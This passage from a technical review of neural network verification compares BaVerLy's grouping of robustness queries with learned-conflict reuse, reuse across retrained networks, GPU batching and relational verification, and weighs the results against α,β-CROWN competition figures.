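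The individual checks also seem too few to explain the whole difference in speedup between the 1s and the 2s. On the five-layer network, BaVerLy took almost the same time for both digits, but MIPVerify took 23.6 hours for the 1s and 8.8 for the 2s. Suppose that for the 2s BaVerLy checked 22 balls individually, twice the number of non-robust ones, and that each check took MIPVerify's average time for that digit. Those checks would have taken about 2.2 of BaVerLy's 5.7 hours. The other 3.5 hours are 40% of MIPVerify's total, compared with 16% by the same calculation for the 1s. The shared part of the work evidently also saved less on the 2s.

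A larger ε makes more balls non-robust. With the small convolutional network at ε = 0.1, 19 of 88 balls were non-robust on the first 100 test images, and grouping cut the time only from 27.9 hours to 19.3. This speedup of 1.4 was the lowest in the runs on mixed images.

### Images the network is unsure about

Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen also looked at which balls needed refinement, using images of the digit 3. They measured the network's confidence as the gap between its highest and second-highest scores. Confidence was lower for the images that BaVerLy had to verify alone than for those it proved in a group. At least half of the images it verified alone were non-robust, and the rest were false alarms.

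Both kinds of image are likely to have low confidence. When the two highest scores are close, a small change to the image can reverse their order, which makes the ball non-robust. A little slack in the bounds at the split layer can also reverse it, which causes a false alarm. In the toy network, query C had a margin of only 0.25 at its centre, compared with 5 for A and 2 for B, and only C needed refinement.

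BaVerLy could use the network's scores, which are available before verification starts, to keep low-confidence images out of its groups. These images would still need individual checks, but the solver could avoid searching the joint problem for counterexamples that very likely exist, and the remaining balls might have tighter joint bounds. However, some low-confidence images might have passed in a group, and each of those would now need a full check. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen do not report trying this.

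### Images of different classes

Grouping fails entirely if a single property has to cover images of different classes. Local robustness requires the score for an image's own class to stay highest, so a region that contains both a 3 and a 7 cannot satisfy the property for either image. BaVerLy therefore handles one class at a time.

The binary variables that identify each ball could in principle also select the property, so that the solver looks for misclassified 3s only inside the balls around 3s. The joint problem would then handle mixed classes correctly, but it would probably be slow, because inputs from different classes move apart as they pass through the network. The shared bounds would have to cover very different values, and many neurons after the split layer would be on for one class and off for another.

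Because BaVerLy sorts images by class, it has fewer to group together when a dataset has many classes. A thousand images spread evenly over ten classes come to 100 per class, but over 100 classes they come to only ten. Poor accuracy also leaves fewer images to group. The CIFAR-10 network classified between 31 and 62 of each 100 images correctly, and BaVerLy had to form its groups from those.

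## Other ways to share work between queries, and how grouping compares

Templates and mini-batches save work because different inputs produce similar values inside the network. Verifiers can also save work in four ways that don't depend on this similarity.

| Method | What the queries share | Why the sharing is valid |
|---|---|---|
| Templates | A proof about a region at a middle layer | The query's values lie inside that region |
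| Mini-batches | Bounds and one exact problem after the split layer | The joint problem covers every ball in the group |
| Learned conflicts | Impossible combinations of neuron states | The later query's region lies inside the earlier one's |
| Reuse between network versions | Templates or a list of case splits | The verifier checks them again on the new network |
| GPU batching | Hardware | The calculations are independent |
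| Relational verification | A perturbation or another link between inputs | The property itself concerns several inputs at once |

### Conflicts from an earlier query

A complete verifier that splits on unstable neurons rules out many combinations of neuron states. It may find, for example, that no counterexample has one particular neuron on and another off. Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, call such a combination a conflict. They record the conflicts from one query and reuse them in narrower queries about the same network, meaning queries whose input region and set of forbidden outputs both lie inside those of the earlier query.

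This is sound because any counterexample to the narrower query is also a counterexample to the wider one, with the same neurons on and off. The wider query has no counterexample with the forbidden combination of states, so the narrower one has none either.

Elsaleh and colleagues added this to Marabou, a complete verifier. At each step of the search, a SAT solver, which checks whether a set of on/off conditions can all hold together, compares the current case with the stored conflicts. The verifier drops any case that contains a conflict. If all but one of a conflict's states already hold, the remaining neuron must be in the opposite state, so the verifier doesn't need to split on it.

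| Task | Solved without reuse | Solved with reuse | Average time without (s) | Average time with (s) | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest safe ε for each of 1,000 MNIST images | 160 | 185 | 315.6 | 233.5 | 1.35 |
| 491 queries about a spacecraft docking controller | 489 | 491 | 84.1 | 43.9 | 1.92 |

The first task is to find each image's critical ε, and each query inherits conflicts only from queries with a larger ε. In the second task, the verifier splits an input region in half whenever it runs out of time, and both halves inherit the conflicts found on the whole region.

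A third task was to find a small set of pixels that determines a traffic-sign classifier's answer whatever the other pixels are. Only 70 of 1,000 images produced any conflicts to reuse. On those 70, reuse reduced the average set size from 848.5 pixels to 844.2.

All these gains come from queries that failed or ran out of time. If the verifier had proved the wider query, it would not need to run the narrower one. Templates and mini-batches, by contrast, share successful proofs.

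### Conflicts do not carry over to another image

The toy network shows what goes wrong if a verifier passes conflicts between balls around different inputs. For the ball of radius 0.5 around (2.25, 1.5), the earlier case analysis found no counterexample with r on and none with r off, which gives two conflicts. Query C, centred on (1.5, 1.75), is not robust, because it contains a counterexample with r off. A verifier that applied the two conflicts to C would discard both cases and wrongly confirm that C is robust. The two balls overlap, but neither lies inside the other.

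Applying all the conflicts from any completed proof to another query would cause the same error. Together, those conflicts rule out every combination of neuron states, so the verifier would report the new query as proved without checking any inputs.

Several images could still share conflicts found by a wider query that covers them all, but a wide region has few conflicts. For example, the smallest box around the balls of A and B contains counterexamples with r on and others with r off, so neither state is a conflict there.

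BaVerLy's joint problem looks more promising, because it leaves out the space between the balls' boxes. Any conflict it yields among the neurons after the split layer holds for every ball in the group, so it would still be valid when the verifier checks a suspect ball alone. At present, Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen pass only the ball's bounds up to the split layer to that check. Their solver, Gurobi, would also have to expose its conflicts in a suitable form.

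### The same query on a changed network

Designers often retrain a network slightly and then want to verify it again. The images stay the same and the weights change, which is the reverse of what grouping addresses.

Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen describe FANC, a 2022 method that builds templates for one network and adapts them to similar ones. Elsaleh and colleagues describe IVAN, which reuses the case splits that worked on an earlier version of a network.

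Neither kind of reuse transfers a finished proof. Suppose retraining changes the toy network's margin from m = s + r − 3 to m = s + r − 5. In the template made by stretching A's box by a factor of 1.8, s is at least 3.2 and r is at least 1.2, so m could now be as low as −0.6 and the template is no longer valid. A's original box, where s is at least 4 and r is at least 2, still gives a margin of at least 1. The old template is a useful starting point, but the verifier has to shrink it and prove it again.

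Old case splits are safer to reuse, because a poor choice of splits wastes time but cannot make the proof wrong. Each split covers both states of a neuron, so the cases together still include every input, whatever the new weights are. The verifier only has to compute new bounds for each case.

A designer could combine this with grouping, since one method shares work between versions of a network and the other between images.

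### Many queries on one GPU

A GPU can multiply the same weights by thousands of sets of values at once. Verifiers use this to process many queries, or many cases of one query, in parallel. Ladner and colleagues report that, in the 2026 competition, the tool CORA passed batches of zonotopes through a network together.

Running queries together on a GPU shares hardware but no reasoning. The GPU does the same arithmetic for each query as it would if the queries ran one after another, whether or not the images are alike. The total time falls because more of the processor is busy, so once it is fully occupied, doubling the number of queries roughly doubles the time.

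GPU verifiers share some reasoning within a query. In *Clip-and-Verify*, Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025) explain that existing tools usually compute the bounds of the middle layers once for the whole query and reuse them for every case the search creates. This is valid because each case covers only part of the query's region. But the bounds are looser than they need to be for any one case, so the search splits more often.

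Their method, now part of α,β-CROWN, tightens these bounds without analysing the network again. For each neuron, the verifier stores linear functions of the input that bound the neuron's value from below and above. When a split rules out part of the region, the verifier shrinks the input box and evaluates the stored functions on the smaller box. In one example, this took 0.3 seconds per case, while a full recomputation took 10 seconds. On some benchmarks, the search needed up to 96% fewer cases.

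### Properties that link several inputs

In all the group experiments so far, a verifier could have answered each query without looking at the other images. Relational verification deals with properties that can't be checked one input at a time.

One such property concerns a universal perturbation, a single change that an attacker applies to every image. Suppose a network misclassifies one image only when a certain pixel becomes at least 0.05 brighter, and another only when the same pixel becomes at least 0.05 darker. Neither image is robust at ε = 0.1, yet no single change makes the network misclassify both. A verifier can prove this only if it requires the two perturbations to be equal. BaVerLy's joint problem doesn't include this constraint, because BaVerLy looks for a counterexample in any one ball.

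*Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement* (2024) shows why the analyses need to interact. In four examples, tightening the bounds for the images together was enough to prove that no common perturbation existed, but tightening them separately was not. The experiments used randomly selected inputs, so the gain came from the shared perturbation, not from similarity between the images.

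Global robustness, another relational property, requires that any two inputs within ε of each other, anywhere in a large region, give outputs that differ by at most a chosen amount. In *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analyse two copies of the network and track the difference between matching neurons. If x1 can lie anywhere between 0 and 10 but differs by at most 0.1 between the two inputs, separate bounds on h1 allow a difference of 10, while tracking the difference limits it to 0.1. When the bounds are too loose for a proof, their verifier handles positive and negative differences as separate cases.

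A verifier cannot use these differences to transfer a proof from one MNIST test image to another. The bounds are tight only when the two inputs are close, and even the most similar test images are too far apart.

### The question of the baseline

The largest doubt about grouping is how it compares with a current GPU verifier, which none of the following studies measured. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen timed BaVerLy only against MIPVerify, a 2017 design, with both running on eight processor threads. Fischer and colleagues compared templates with DeepZ, and Das and colleagues with DeepZ and boxes.

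Running the same verifier with and without a new method is a sensible way to measure what the method adds, but a designer can't tell from that comparison which tool will finish a test set first.

Another reason to expect BaVerLy's gain to shrink on a faster verifier is that part of it comes from sharing the time MIPVerify spends on bounds. Zhou and colleagues compared their GPU procedure for tightening bounds with Gurobi, the solver behind BaVerLy. A round took 0.0028 seconds on the GPU and 2.47 seconds with Gurobi, even though they stopped Gurobi after ten steps, and the accuracy was about the same. Sharing bounds saves little when they take so little time to compute, so grouping would also have to shorten the search to save much time.

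### What the competition results allow

The results in the report by Ladner and colleagues give some idea of what α,β-CROWN can do. The time limits below are averages based on the total time allowed for each set of queries.

| Networks | Queries | Time limit per query | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven layers of 250 neurons, for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and house numbers | 180 | 30 s | 25 | 127 | 28 |
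| Networks from older benchmarks, some altered to have more unstable neurons | 120 | 3 min | 96 | 24 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 networks with 17 or more convolutional layers | 200 | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Convolutional networks, with many queries chosen to be hard | 60 | 6 min | 27 | 11 | 22 |

The first row is the closest match to BaVerLy's fully connected networks. On the network with five layers of 100 neurons, BaVerLy averaged 3.6 minutes per correctly classified image. A verifier that settled each of those queries within 30 seconds would be at least seven times as fast, without grouping.

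But the first row doesn't show that α,β-CROWN would manage this. Most of its 152 answers were counterexamples, which an attack can often find quickly, while 349 of BaVerLy's 381 images needed a proof. A deliberately simple competitor, which ran an attack and then an incomplete verifier, solved 147 of the same 180 queries, so the set contains few queries that a complete verifier could solve and simpler methods could not. The networks also differ in training, which can matter more than size.

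Verifiers now do much better on ACAS Xu, the aircraft networks that Katz and colleagues verified in 2017. The original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, α,β-CROWN solved all 186 queries with a limit of 116 seconds each. However, these networks have only five inputs, so a verifier can cut the input region into small pieces, which is much less practical for an image of 784 pixels.

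Small image classifiers can still be difficult for a recent complete verifier. The MNIST network in Elsaleh and colleagues' experiment has two layers of 256 neurons, about as many neurons as BaVerLy's five-layer network. Even with conflict reuse, Marabou found the largest safe ε for fewer than a fifth of the images. This task is harder than BaVerLy's because each image required several queries, some close to the ε where robustness fails.

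These figures are not directly comparable, but they make it likely that a current GPU verifier would settle the easier images much faster than BaVerLy. Grouping might or might not help on the smaller, harder set that remained. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen have published their code and data, so other researchers could run α,β-CROWN on the same networks and images.

### Adding grouping to a GPU verifier

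Templates would fit into α,β-CROWN fairly easily. The verifier already computes bounds for the neurons in each middle layer, and it could compare these bounds with a box template before starting its search. A match would let it skip the whole search, not just the analysis of a few layers.

But the queries with long searches are probably the least likely to match. Fischer and colleagues found no ball that a template confirmed but DeepZ could not. If templates match only queries that a fast verifier can prove anyway, they save almost nothing on the difficult ones. A trial on a sample of queries, as in FastCert, could show whether this is so before the main run.

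BaVerLy's method of learning the group size would work with any verifier, because it needs only the number of balls proved and the time taken. The competition's file format allows one query to cover several separate boxes, so a designer could already submit a group of ε-balls of the same class as one query. But the format doesn't require a tool to share work between the boxes, so the tool may treat each one as a separate case.

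A more interesting possibility is to share the linear functions that Zhou and colleagues store. In the toy network, the smallest box around the balls of A and B has x1 and x2 each between 0.5 and 4.5. Throughout this box s equals x1 + x2, and r is never negative, so

m ≥ x1 + x2 − 3

No bound could prove the property on the whole box, because the property fails at (0.5, 0.5). But x1 + x2 is at least 4 throughout both A's ball and B's, so evaluating the same function on each ball gives m ≥ 1, which proves both queries. The verifier analyses the network only once, and the points between the balls cause no false alarm.

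Zhou and colleagues use stored functions in this way only for parts of a single query's region. With real images, a box around several balls would make many more neurons unstable, and the functions could become too loose to prove anything. Tjeng and colleagues had a similar problem when they reused one set of bounds for all images. But those bounds were fixed intervals, whereas a linear function gives a tighter bound when the verifier evaluates it on a smaller region. A test on groups of similar images would show whether the bounds become tight enough.
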